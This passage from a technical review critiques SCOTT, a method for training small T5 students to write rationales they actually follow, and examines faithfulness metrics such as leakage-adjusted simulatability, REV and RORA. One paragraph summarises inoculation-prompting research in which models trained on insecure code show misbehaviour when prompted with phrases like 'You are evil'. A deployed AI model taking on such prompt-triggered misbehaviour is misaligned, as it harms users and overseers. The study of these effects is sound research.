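Wang and colleagues say they use the tags to avoid confusing the student about its task. Amazon Science adds that the student may see a question several times with different answers, and that the tags keep this from harming performance.

A student without tags would not necessarily be confused by seeing both answers to a question. If each rationale clearly supports its answer, the student can tell from the rationale which answer to give, so it needs the tag only when the rationale is unclear. Suppose the rationale is the remark that the back is not a fruit. Without a tag, the student has no basis for choosing between the two answers it has seen. With a [Factual] tag, it can use what it knows about the question and answer "no". This helps accuracy, perhaps substantially, since many of the teacher's rationales are poor. But relying on the question is the shortcut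 that the counterfactual pairs are supposed to remove, so the tags may protect accuracy partly by keeping that shortcut available.

Wang and colleagues report no results for students trained without tags, so we don't know how large this trade-off is. Their code has an option to switch the tags off, so the comparison would be easy to run.

Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* that practice in giving wrong answers may confuse a student instead of teaching it to reason more faithfully. They trained two T5 students on CommonsenseQA with rationales from Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B, and compared counterfactual training with the side-task design. With counterfactual training, accuracy was 12.7 points lower for the 220-million-parameter student and 6.2 points lower for the 770-million-parameter one.

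Their comparison can't isolate that cause. The counterfactual student has to write a rationale before answering and the side-task student doesn't, which alone can change accuracy. The comparison lacks a student that writes its rationale first but trains only on factual examples. Their test of adding counterfactual training to the side-task design is more informative. The smaller student lost 4.7 points, and the larger one gained a negligible 0.3. If wrong answers do confuse students, the problem seems to lessen with student size, and Wang and colleagues' main students were larger still, at three billion parameters. In the loss that Hendriks and colleagues use, only the counterfactual examples supply a rationale along with the question, so their students could tell counterfactual examples from factual ones even without tags. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen without that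 cue.

### Does the habit carry over to factual mode?

The paper does not state which tag the students received at test time, but the released code puts [Factual] before the question and again at the start of the student's output. It does the same in the two tests where Wang and colleagues change the rationale. In one, they give the student a rationale that the teacher wrote for the gold answer. In the other, they replace half of the tokens in the student's own rationale with random ones. No test in the code gives the student a rationale for a wrong answer under [Factual], and none uses the [Counterfactual] tag.

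The code also keeps the version of the student with the lowest loss on factual examples. This is sensible if the goal is accuracy, but it doesn't favor versions that follow their rationales more closely.

The test with random tokens offers some evidence that counterfactual training carries over to factual mode. A student that never reads its rationale in factual mode should lose no accuracy when random tokens replace half of it, and Wang and colleagues found that students with counterfactual training lost more accuracy than those without. The training therefore has some effect in factual mode. But damaged text may simply disrupt the student, and a student that gets worse when its rationale is damaged won't necessarily switch to "yes" when it reads a coherent argument for "yes".

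Inoculation prompting, a technique developed for a different problem, gives some idea of how well a tag confines what a model learns. Developers train a model on examples of an unwanted trait but add a prompt that asks for the trait, so that the model associates the trait with the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way on insecure code did not show wider misbehaviour under ordinary prompts, although a prompt like "You are evil" easily triggered it. If the [Counterfactual] tag works like the prompt used in training, the student might follow its rationale only when the tag is present.

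Other results suggest that such boundaries are unreliable. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special token as the marker and found that other prompts could also elicit the behaviour, often even ordinary English synonyms. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it was in during training. That evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models. If it applies here, it favours carry-over, because the two kinds of example share the same question and format and differ at first only in the tag. But Wang and colleagues' student trains on both tags side by side, so it gets plenty of practice telling them apart. The comparison is also between unwanted traits in chat models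 and a T5 student's habit of reading its rationale, so I would put little weight on it either way.

To test this directly, one can give the student a counterfactual rationale *r′* under [Factual], on new questions it normally gets right, and count how often it switches to the counterfactual answer *a′*. Some students may follow a wrong rationale anyway, so the test also needs a second student with the same factual training but no counterfactual pairs. If the student with counterfactual training switches much more often, it has learned to follow its rationale under [Factual] too. If it switches often under [Counterfactual] but rarely under [Factual], it has learned to follow the rationale only under the [Counterfactual] tag. On yes/no questions, a student could also switch under [Counterfactual] by merely flipping its answer. Giving it a rationale for the gold answer under that tag would detect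 this, because a student that flips its answer would contradict the rationale.

The test would be worth repeating without the concluding sentence of *r′*. A student that still switches to "yes" after reading only that picking strawberries is gentle exercise must be using the reason, while one that stops switching was probably copying the conclusion.

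## What does leakage-adjusted simulatability measure, and does the adjustment work?

Wang and colleagues mainly measured faithfulness by testing how much the student's unaltered rationales helped a simulator predict the student's answers. They call this leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), after a metric from 2020, but the formula in their paper leaves out the adjustment for leakage. The adjusted and unadjusted scores can differ a lot, and neither reliably separates a rationale that gives a good reason from one that restates the answer.

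Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed the metric in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* because researchers at the time mostly judged a model's rationales by how closely they resembled human ones. They usually used BLEU, a score based on the phrases that two texts share. If the right answer is A and the model answers B, a rationale for A will tend to score higher than one for B, because the human rationale also argues for A. But a rationale for A doesn't explain why the model chose B. Hase and colleagues instead wanted to measure whether a rationale helps an observer predict the model's answer.

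### How the score works

A simulator can predict "no" on the strawberry question without using the student's reasons. It may predict "no" from the question alone, or the rationale may state the answer, which Hase and colleagues call label leakage. To tell these cases apart, the simulator makes three predictions for each question: from the question and rationale together, from the question alone, and from the rationale alone.

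A single fine-tuned T5-Base model with 220 million parameters, the simulator, makes all three predictions. Hase and colleagues trained it to predict the answers that the studied model gave, right or wrong. They removed the whole question or the whole rationale from a random share of the training inputs, a technique called input dropout. Without it, the simulator relied too heavily on the rationales and, given only a question, did worse than a model trained only on questions. That lower question-only accuracy would have made the rationales look more helpful than they were.

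Hase and colleagues tuned the dropout separately for each dataset, choosing the weights that gave the best accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, half of the training weight went to questions with rationales and half to questions alone, so the simulator never trained on rationales alone. Its predictions from rationales alone still determined which rationales counted as leaking. Those predictions were presumably usable, since the weights were chosen for accuracy, but this seems a weak basis for sorting the data. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies, contradicts or has no bearing on another, rationales alone got a fifth of the weight.

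To write the score down, let $\mathbb{1}[\hat{a} \mid \cdot]$ equal 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the model's answer $\hat{a}$ from whatever follows the bar, and 0 otherwise. A rationale leaks if $\mathbb{1}[\hat{a} \mid r] = 1$. With $n_0$ non-leaking and $n_1$ leaking cases,

$$\text{LAS}_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{non-leaking}} \big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{a} \mid q, r] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{a} \mid q]\big), \qquad \text{LAS}_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{leaking}} \big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{a} \mid q, r] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{a} \mid q]\big),$$

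$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1).$$

A case counts as +1 if the rationale turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. The raw simulatability gain is the average of these scores over all cases, without splitting them into groups.

Here is an invented example with 100 cases:

| Group | Cases | Simulator accuracy, question only | Simulator accuracy, question and rationale | Gain in points |
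|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60% | 100% | +40 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| All cases | 100 | 60% | 88% | +28 |

The raw gain is +28 points. LAS is the plain average of +40 and −20, which is +10. The raw gain is high because the leaking group is large, even though the other rationales misled the simulator.

Equal weighting makes each non-leaking case in this example count four times as much as a leaking one. If the simulator got two more of the 20 non-leaking cases right, LAS would rise by 5 points and the raw gain by only 2. With 97 leaking cases and 3 non-leaking ones, one more correct prediction on a non-leaking case would raise LAS by almost 17 points.

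The number of groups the data is split into has little effect on the score. Hase and colleagues also sorted cases by estimated probability of leakage into 2 to 100 groups, and the score typically changed by less than a point.

### What the adjustment leaves in

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault. By their simulator's estimate, human-written rationales leak about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and about 97% of the time on SNLI. People usually say what their reasons lead to, and it would be odd to penalize a student for ending its explanation with "so the answer is no." A rationale can also leak without stating a conclusion. "Picking strawberries means hours of stooping, which hurts a bad back" suggests "no" even to a reader who hasn't seen the question. The equal weighting is meant to keep leaking cases from dominating the score, so that it reflects what the rationales say.

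This is a sound defence of rationales that leak, but it doesn't show that the metric corrects for leakage. In the leaking group, the simulator can get the answer from the rationale in one condition and has only the question in the other, so the difference between the two includes the full benefit of having the answer. If all 80 leaking rationales in the example consisted only of the words "the answer is no" or "the answer is yes", LAS₁ would still be +40. If the other 20 rationales had no effect, LAS would be +20 for a set of rationales that contained no reasons.

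Hase and colleagues justify the grouping with a causal argument that holding leakage constant should block its influence on the simulator. That would work if both sides of the comparison contained the leak, but the question-only side never does. The grouping therefore changes how much weight the leaking cases get without removing the leak from them.

One of the paper's examples shows the effect. John finds his old water hose near his car, and the model must choose between a garden shed, a hardware store and a garage. It answers "garage" and explains that a garage is the only place to find old water hoses. The rationale is false and adds almost nothing to the answer, but the case scored +1 because the T5 simulator predicted the model's answer correctly with the rationale but not with the question alone.

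The non-leaking group also has a problem on yes/no questions, because a simulator that fails to predict "no" from the rationale has predicted "yes". The group therefore consists of rationales that seemed to argue for the other answer and uninformative ones on which the simulator guessed wrong. Uninformative rationales on which it guessed right count as leaking. This matters less for the three-option datasets that Hase and colleagues used, but two of Wang and colleagues' four datasets have only two options.

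Leakage is also hard to remove by training. Hase and colleagues trained models to write rationales that let the simulator predict the answer when it also had the question, and penalised rationales that were enough on their own. In one CommonsenseQA model, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. But when they used their more stable optimisation method and compared four LAS scores with and without this training, only one showed a statistically significant change.

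### Checks against people

To test whether a T5 model could reasonably stand in for a person, three of the researchers took the simulator's role on 600 cases. For each case, one predicted the answer from the question, another from the rationale and another from both. Their results matched T5's fairly well on which rationales leak, with a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the scores of individual cases, the correlation was only 0.29.

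Disagreements about leakage affect LAS most when they involve cases that T5 classed as non-leaking, because these are usually the minority but get half the total weight. The researchers could name the answer from 87 of the 214 rationales in this group, or 41%. The sample was deliberately balanced, so the share in the full data may be different. Of the 159 cases that T5 scored +1, the researchers agreed on 50 and scored another 104 as 0, often because they could already predict the answer from the question.

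The researchers were an imperfect standard too. They had no training period, while the T5 simulator had learned from many of the studied model's answers. They also matched the datasets' labels only 70% to 72% of the time.

In a separate test, paid online raters judged on a five-point scale how well each rationale explained the answer. The ratings had no clear relation to LAS. On both datasets, the best predictor of the ratings was whether the simulator could name the answer from the rationale alone, even though raters were instructed to give low marks to rationales that only repeat the answer. Perhaps people like an explicit conclusion, or perhaps good reasons tend to reveal the answer.

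The scores also varied with the random seed and the choice of simulator. One model design scored −15.8 on SNLI with one seed and −5.6 and −4.7 with two others. When Hase and colleagues replaced the T5 simulator with RoBERTa-Large, the SNLI score for human-written rationales dropped from 4.3 to −1.1. A difference of a few LAS points between two students therefore means little unless it appears across seeds and simulators.

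### The formula in the SCOTT paper

Wang and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues and call their own score LAS, but for the teacher's rationales they define it as

$$\text{Acc}(q, r \to a^*) - \text{Acc}(q \to a^*),$$

where Acc is the accuracy of a simulator that predicts the gold answer $a^*$. For the student's rationales, the simulator predicts the student's own answer instead. The paper describes no leakage groups and no prediction from the rationale alone, without which one can't form them. As printed, this is the raw simulatability gain.

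Raw gain and LAS can rank two students in opposite orders. Suppose the student behind the 100 cases in the table above is compared with an invented second student, half of whose rationales leak. The second student's leaking rationales raise the simulator's accuracy from 60% to 100%, as the first student's do, and its non-leaking ones raise it from 60% to 70%. Its raw gain is slightly lower than the first student's (+25 against +28), even though it gives the answer away less often and its non-leaking rationales help. Its LAS is higher, at +25 against +10.

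For the teacher, the printed formula matches Rationale Quality (RQ), a metric that Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith had already proposed. RQ compares a simulator's accuracy on the gold answer with and without the rationale, and it does not correct for leakage. Evidence about RQ therefore applies directly to Wang and colleagues' comparison of decoding methods.

### What a restated answer scores

In 2022, Chan and colleagues proposed FRAME, a framework for evaluating rationale metrics. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, ran a simple stress test that compared human-written rationales with three kinds of text that no reader would accept as a better explanation. The first was a bare statement such as "The answer is True." The second was the human rationale with that sentence added at the end. The third was a vacuous rationale, which only combines the question and the answer into a statement,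 such as "Someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries."

A good metric would give the human rationale about the same score with and without the added sentence, and the other two texts much less. Jiang and colleagues used T5-Base simulators on StrategyQA, where the human rationale is a list of relevant facts, and on ECQA, a set of fuller human rationales for CommonsenseQA:

| Dataset and metric | Human rationale | Human rationale plus answer | Vacuous rationale | Answer alone |
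|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| StrategyQA, LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| ECQA, RQ | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.432 |
| ECQA, LAS | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 |

On StrategyQA, a sentence that states the answer without giving reasons raises the simulator's accuracy by 40.6 points, almost three times as much as the human facts do. This is probably the highest possible score, because a simulator that reads the answer should always be right. Its accuracy from the question alone would then be 59.4%.

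These results also help explain why Wang and colleagues' human-written rationales scored below the teacher's greedy ones on StrategyQA. Jiang and colleagues' human rationales had a similarly low gain, and adding one sentence with the answer almost tripled it. Both teams probably used the facts that come with the dataset. If so, the human rationales scored low because they list facts without stating the conclusion, while the teacher's rationales usually end with it.

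A slightly larger share of rationales with an explicit conclusion could also account for the seven points that contrastive decoding gained over greedy decoding on StrategyQA.

LAS does no better in this test. On StrategyQA, it gives the vacuous rationale more than five times the score of the human facts. On ECQA, the adjustment makes the ranking worse, because RQ gives the human rationale and the bare answer almost the same score, while LAS scores the bare answer clearly higher. LAS is also undefined when every rationale states the answer, because the non-leaking group is then empty and $n_0$ is zero, a problem that Jiang and colleagues credit to earlier work by Pruthi and colleagues.

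Wang and colleagues might have struggled to compute LAS if they had tried, because a simulator might have classed very few of the teacher's rationales as non-leaking.

### Measuring new information

A vacuous rationale can also serve as the baseline, as in *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022), which measures how much another rationale adds to it. For the strawberry question, *REV* would compare a model that reads only "Someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries" with one that reads this sentence and the student's rationale.

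The theory behind REV is conditional V-information, where V is a family of models, such as all the versions of T5 that one could obtain by fine-tuning. The conditional entropy $H_V(Y \mid B)$ is the lowest average value of $-\log P(Y)$ that any model in the family can reach when it sees the vacuous rationale *B*. It measures how uncertain the best such model remains about the answer *Y*. The information that a rationale *R* adds is the drop in this uncertainty:

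$$I_V(R \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid R, B).$$

In practice, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one T5-Large model, $g'$, to predict the answer from the vacuous rationale *b*, and another, *g*, to predict it from *b* and the rationale *r*. The score for one case is

$$\text{REV} = \log g(a \mid r, b) - \log g'(a \mid b).$$

If $g'$ gives "no" a probability of 0.80 and $g$ gives it 0.95, the score is about 0.17 with natural logarithms. A score near zero means the rationale added almost nothing to the vacuous one, and a negative score means the rationale made the answer less likely.

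REV has an advantage over LAS because its models are trained on human rationales and gold answers. The LAS simulator is trained on the rationales and answers of the model under study, so it can pick up accidental links between them. If a student tends to begin with "People" when it is about to answer "no", the simulator can learn to predict "no" from that word, even though the word doesn't help a human reader. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to a model's inputs until its rationales degenerated, LAS changed less than the other metrics. They suggest that the LAS simulator had overfitted to the degenerate rationales.

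Chen and colleagues asked raters to judge rationales from four sources on 230 ECQA questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the raters. LAS and RQ reversed the order of two of them, scoring a model that wrote its rationale first above one that answered first. For 80% of 250 rationales from GPT-3, the sign of the REV score matched people's judgment of whether the rationale supported the answer. RQ and LAS gave more than half of the 250 a score of zero, which might mean either that the rationale was useless or that the simulator could already predict the answer without it.

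REV is weak because its baseline contains the answer. If $g'$ infers "no" from the phrase "would not enjoy" with a probability of 0.999, even a perfect rationale can add at most 0.001. On a yes/no dataset, this can happen for nearly every question. In Jiang and colleagues' StrategyQA test, the human-written facts scored −0.038 and the bare statement of the answer scored 0.147.

REV did well on their ECQA test, scoring the human rationale 0.284 and the bare answer −0.010. In that test, the models get a sentence that contains the answer among other words, but not the list of options, so they can't reliably identify which words are the answer. This creates another loophole, because a rationale that merely repeats the question helps them identify the answer. Jiang and colleagues report a REV score of 0.436 for such a rationale, higher than for any rationale in their two main tests.

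### Training an evaluator to ignore the leak

Jiang and colleagues designed RORA (Robust Free-Text Rationale Evaluation) to stop the evaluating model from using the leak. In the rationale "Picking strawberries means hours of stooping. So the answer is no," for example, the second sentence leaks the answer.

Jiang and colleagues first look for words that give answers away. They train a very small model to predict the answer from the rationale alone, then use integrated gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the prediction. They average these contributions over the whole dataset and flag every token above a threshold. They use a small model because it is unlikely to follow an argument and has to rely on giveaway words such as "no".

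Another model then rewrites the flagged words once for each possible answer. In the "yes" version of the dataset, the strawberry rationale becomes "Picking strawberries means hours of stooping. So the answer is yes". In the "no" version, it still ends with "no". The gold answer stays "no" in both. Every rationale in the "yes" version leaks "yes", whatever the gold answer is, so the leaking words no longer help to predict it. The sentence about stooping still helps, because it is the same in both versions.

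Deleting the flagged words would be simpler, but the gaps can reveal what was removed. English puts "not" after an auxiliary verb, so a gap between "would" and "enjoy" probably held a negation. In pilot experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that models exploited such gaps.

Finally, the evaluator, with parameters Φ, trains on all the versions with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = \sum_{e} \Big( \mathcal{L}^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \mathcal{L}^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big).$$

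Here $\mathcal{L}^e$ is the ordinary prediction loss on version *e*, and *w* is a dummy factor that scales the evaluator's outputs up or down. The second term is a penalty that grows if rescaling the outputs would reduce the loss on some version. An evaluator that relies on the leaking words will assign high probability to a wrong answer wherever those words contradict the gold answer. Scaling down its outputs would reduce its loss there, so it incurs the penalty. This pushes the evaluator towards features that predict the answer equally well in every version.

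The RORA score is the average of

$$\log P_\Phi(a \mid q, r) - \log P_\Theta(a \mid q)$$

over the original, unedited test rationales, where Θ is a separate model that sees only the question. There is a neat contrast with Wang and colleagues' counterfactual pairs. They change the rationale and the answer together so that the student learns to read the rationale. Jiang and colleagues change the leaking words and keep the answer fixed so that the evaluator learns to ignore those words.

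RORA passes the stress test that the other metrics fail:

| Dataset | Human rationale | Human rationale plus answer | Vacuous rationale | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| ECQA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 |

Under RORA, adding the answer to the human rationale barely changes the rationale's score, and the answer alone scores far lower. When Jiang and colleagues removed the detection, the editing and the penalty, the bare answer's score on StrategyQA rose to 0.673, while the human facts scored 0.121, so these steps account for the improvement. But they designed RORA to handle this kind of leak, and a fixed sentence like "The answer is True" is about the easiest leak to detect.

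Raters also scored rationales from four models on all 229 questions in the StrategyQA test set. For individual rationales, RORA's correlation with their scores was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. RQ ranked the four models in the same order as the raters did, and LAS swapped the top two, but Jiang and colleagues don't report a correlation for individual rationales for either metric. The raters had to judge how much a rationale added beyond the question and answer, which is close to what RORA measures.

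A correlation of 0.36 leaves plenty of disagreement. RORA also requires several trained models and careful choices of two settings, the threshold for flagging words and λ. If the threshold is too high, some leaks survive, and if λ is above about 100, all the scores fall towards zero. The editing may also remove words that a rationale needs because they give away the answer. If "not" often appears in rationales for "no", for example, the editing may remove it from a rationale that says the strawberries do not grow at waist height. Jiang and colleagues report that the rewriting usually restores words that didn't need to be removed, but this applies only to words without a strong link to the answer.

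RORA also doesn't measure whether a rationale is true. It could be computed for a student's own answers, but Jiang and colleagues tested it on the correct ones. Their results show how well a rationale supports the right answer, but evaluating a distilled student requires knowing how its rationale relates to the answer it gives, right or wrong.

### Predicting the answers to other questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023, a different team from REV's) avoids leakage without having to detect it, by using a model's rationale for one question to predict its answers to others. If a student explains that stooping hurts a bad back, a reader would expect it to answer "no" when asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy weeding a garden. A rationale that only restates the answer to the first question doesn't help the reader predict the answer to a new one.

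They call this counterfactual simulatability and measure it with two scores. Precision is the share of new questions that the model answers as the rationale led people to expect. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so a rationale scores higher if it implies answers to more varied questions. For StrategyQA, language models wrote ten new questions per rationale, and three people judged whether the rationale implied an answer to each. Questions without an implied answer didn't count.

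In one example, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. A simulator that saw only the original question and its rationale could not have detected this inconsistency.

To check the method, Chen, Zhong and colleagues made models justify an answer they had rejected. Precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score detects rationales that don't match the model's behaviour. With ordinary rationales written before the answer, precision was 77.3% for GPT-3.5 and 81.1% for GPT-4. Rationales written after the answer did about as well, at 76.8% and 83.9%. Both models are now old, and guessing would be right about half the time on these yes/no questions.

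Precision was almost uncorrelated with how convincing people found a rationale (about 0.01 to 0.02), although the raters agreed with each other moderately well (about 0.38). A developer who selects rationales that people find convincing therefore can't expect them to be better guides to the model's behaviour.

The method would be harder to apply to a small student. The reader has to fill gaps in the rationale with their own knowledge, such as the fact that weeding involves stooping. A student that doesn't know this may answer "yes" about weeding even though it followed its rationale on the strawberry question, which will lower its precision. Chen, Zhong and colleagues accept this because checking what a model knows about every new question would take too long. The score can also be too high, since a student that says "no" whenever a question pairs an ailment with a chore would match the reader's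 prediction about weeding without using its rationale.

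## Did SCOTT's students follow their rationales more, and did accuracy suffer?

Wang and colleagues tested their method with T5-3B students (three billion parameters) on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, CREAK and QASC. The labels for the official test sets weren't public, so they tested on the official development sets and held out part of the training data as new development sets. They ran every experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results. To score the rationales, they fine-tuned T5-large simulators to predict each student's answers.

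One baseline was the teacher, GPT-NeoX, prompted to write a rationale and then answer. The other systems were students. One learned from human-written rationales, one from greedy rationales, and two from contrastive rationales, one using an empty string as the contrast and the other a wrong answer. Every student except the one taught from human rationales was trained with and without the counterfactual loss. The full method, SCOTT, combines contrastive rationales with the counterfactual loss. T5 and GPT-NeoX are now several years old, so the differences between training methods matter more than the scores.

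### Better teacher or counterfactual loss?

The table gives each system's raw simulatability gain in percentage points. The numbers are bar labels from an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' paper, listed in the order of the bars.

| Source of rationales | Counterfactual loss | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | CREAK | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, prompted | – | 11.7 | 1.1 | 7.6 | 32.0 |
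| Human | no | 8.7 | 3.4 | 14.0 | 43.8 |
| Greedy | no | 10.6 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 41.4 |
| Greedy | yes | 15.2 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 39.9 |
| Contrast with empty string | no | 13.2 | 22.4 | 17.3 | 42.6 |
| Contrast with empty string | yes | 17.7 | 28.5 | 18.4 | 46.6 |
| Contrast with wrong answer | no | 16.0 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 42.7 |
| Contrast with wrong answer | yes | 17.9 | 29.4 | 21.9 | 45.3 |

On all four datasets, both SCOTT students score higher than the ordinary student trained on greedy rationales. For the wrong-answer version, the improvement ranges from 3.9 points on QASC to 10.0 on StrategyQA.

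The better teacher contributes less of this than one might expect. Without the counterfactual loss, switching from greedy to wrong-answer rationales adds 5.4 points on CommonsenseQA but only 1.3 or 1.4 on the other three datasets. On QASC, the same switch raised the score of the teacher's own rationales by 12.3 points. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because one simulator predicts gold answers and the other predicts the student's, but most of the teacher's improvement doesn't show up in the students' scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that a more consistent teacher trains a more faithful student, but the evidence for this is weak outside CommonsenseQA.

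The counterfactual loss on its own has mixed effects. When students train on greedy rationales, adding the loss raises the score by 4.6 points on CommonsenseQA and 6.2 on StrategyQA, but lowers it by 0.2 on CREAK and 1.5 on QASC. Wang and colleagues write that students trained with the counterfactual loss score higher than those trained without it, but the CREAK and QASC results are exceptions.

With contrastive rationales, the counterfactual loss raises the student's score in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 8.6 points. Averaged over the four datasets, the wrong-answer teacher and the counterfactual loss each add just over 2 points to the greedy student's score when used alone, and 6.7 when used together. The loss may add less with greedy rationales because a greedy rationale for a wrong answer often fails to support that answer, so the student can't learn much from the pair.

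Differences of one or two points are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the spread across seeds. It also reports only the simulator's gain, not its accuracy with and without the rationale, so a higher score could mean that the rationale became more helpful or that the student's answers became harder to predict from the question. The human-taught student's score of 3.4 on StrategyQA may be low because its rationales, like the dataset's own lists of facts, don't state a conclusion.

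### Accuracy on the same four datasets

Wang and colleagues describe the accuracy of all the distilled students as comparable:

| Source of rationales | Counterfactual loss | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | CREAK | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, prompted | – | 38.4 | 55.3 | 67.7 | 32.6 |
| Human | no | 75.7 | 63.6 | 81.4 | 68.6 |
| Greedy | no | 75.2 | 61.5 | 79.9 | 65.0 |
| Greedy | yes | 75.0 | 60.7 | 79.7 | 63.7 |
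| Contrast with empty string | no | 74.9 | 61.4 | 79.5 | 62.1 |
| Contrast with empty string | yes | 74.9 | 61.5 | 79.3 | 63.0 |
| Contrast with wrong answer | no | 75.3 | 60.6 | 80.2 | 64.0 |
| Contrast with wrong answer | yes | 75.4 | 60.8 | 78.5 | 63.5 |

Adding the counterfactual loss changes accuracy by between −1.7 and +0.9 points, with an average drop of 0.3 points across all twelve comparisons. The full method is at most 2.0 points less accurate than ordinary greedy distillation.

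The gap to the human-taught student is wider. That student is the most accurate on every dataset, and on QASC it beats the two SCOTT students by 5.1 and 5.6 points. Wang and colleagues suspect it gains this advantage by answering without using its rationales, a shortcut they think it learns because human rationales are less consistent with the answers.

This explanation fits QASC poorly. On that dataset, the human rationales scored higher with the simulator than the greedy ones, and the student trained on them scored higher than the student trained on greedy ones. Yet the human-taught student's lead is largest there. A simpler explanation is that human rationales contain more of the relevant facts, and that more of what they state is true.

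On StrategyQA, none of the students did much better than guessing. They scored about 61%, close to the 59% that a far smaller T5 model seems to have reached in Jiang and colleagues' tests when given only the question. Wang and colleagues didn't train a student on answers without rationales, so their experiments can't show whether learning to write rationales helped accuracy.

### Larger students

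Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with students of 220 million and 770 million parameters. Larger students were more accurate but had lower simulatability scores. At every size, the SCOTT students had higher simulatability scores than the baselines and similar accuracy. The chart of these results doesn't include the dataset's name, but of the four datasets, only CommonsenseQA fits its scale.

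They attribute this to a larger model's ability to store more of the knowledge that the questions require, which also makes it better at answering without the rationale. This would make the method less useful, since developers generally want the most capable student they can afford to run.

The lower scores could also come from the metric. A larger student answers more questions correctly, so a simulator that can answer many of them correctly can predict more of that student's answers without the rationale. If it predicts 60% of a small student's answers from the question alone and 80% of a large student's, the rationale can add up to 40 points for the small student but only 20 for the large one, however closely the large one follows it. Editing the rationales of students of all three sizes would help to tell these explanations apart, but the paper reports editing tests only for the main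 students.

### Damaging and replacing the rationale

Wang and colleagues ran their two editing tests on CommonsenseQA and CREAK. They either damaged the student's rationale by randomising half of its tokens or refined it by substituting one written for the gold answer. The teacher wrote the substitutes with the same decoding method that had produced the student's training data, and the human-taught student received human rationales. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

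| Source of rationales | Counterfactual loss | CommonsenseQA, damaged | CommonsenseQA, refined | CREAK, damaged | CREAK, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | no | −1.1 | +22.8 | −2.5 | +11.8 |
| Greedy | no | −12.3 | +23.7 | −7.7 | +15.2 |
| Greedy | yes | −54.4 | +23.8 | −11.2 | +14.9 |
| Contrast with empty string | no | −28.0 | +24.4 | −6.4 | +17.6 |
| Contrast with empty string | yes | −57.9 | +24.5 | −16.7 | +17.9 |
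| Contrast with wrong answer | no | −21.3 | +24.2 | −9.9 | +18.6 |
| Contrast with wrong answer | yes | −61.0 | +24.6 | −17.4 | +20.1 |

The damage test gives the clearest evidence that the counterfactual loss changes the student. On CommonsenseQA, for the student trained on greedy rationales, adding the loss increases the accuracy drop from 12.3 to 54.4 points. Using a better teacher without the loss increases the drop to at most 28.0 points. On CREAK, the loss also increases the drop in every pairing, but by less. Without the loss, a better teacher makes little difference on CREAK, and the student trained on empty-string rationales loses slightly less accuracy than the one trained on greedy rationales.

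With damaged rationales, the two SCOTT students get only 17.0% and 14.4% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. They probably often output something that isn't one of the options, perhaps a word copied from the damaged text. This indicates that they rely heavily on the text in the decoder, though not necessarily on its arguments.

In the refinement test, the student with wrong-answer contrast and the counterfactual loss gains the most on both datasets, but this is weak evidence for SCOTT because the students start from different accuracies. Adding each gain to the accuracy in the previous table gives the final accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, every student ends up between 98.5% and 100%, so there was hardly any room for one to do better than another. On CREAK, the wrong-answer student reaches 98.6% with the counterfactual loss and 98.8% without it,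 so its larger gain with the loss comes entirely from its lower starting point. The counterfactual loss also changes the final accuracy by half a point or less for the other two kinds of machine-written rationale.

Final scores on CREAK differ by teacher, from about 95% for greedy rationales to almost 99% for wrong-answer ones. But the students received different rationales, and those written with a wrong-answer contrast may have made the gold answer clearer, in which case even identical students would have scored differently. The replacement rationales may also contain the gold answer, so a student could succeed by copying it.

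The two tests give conflicting results about the human-taught student. Wang and colleagues infer from its loss of 1.1 points that it largely ignores its rationales. But when they gave it human rationales for the gold answer, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.7% to 98.5%, which would be impossible if it ignored them. It apparently uses a rationale that clearly points to an answer, and relies on the question when the rationale is garbled. For many purposes, this is preferable to falling below chance.

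### Accuracy in later comparisons

Later papers that use SCOTT as a baseline give a less favourable picture of its accuracy. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, introduced a rival method called FRODO and reported these accuracies for T5-3B:

| Training | StrategyQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.1 | 67.8 |
| Ordinary rationale distillation | 65.1 | 72.0 |
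| SCOTT | 61.5 | 65.0 |

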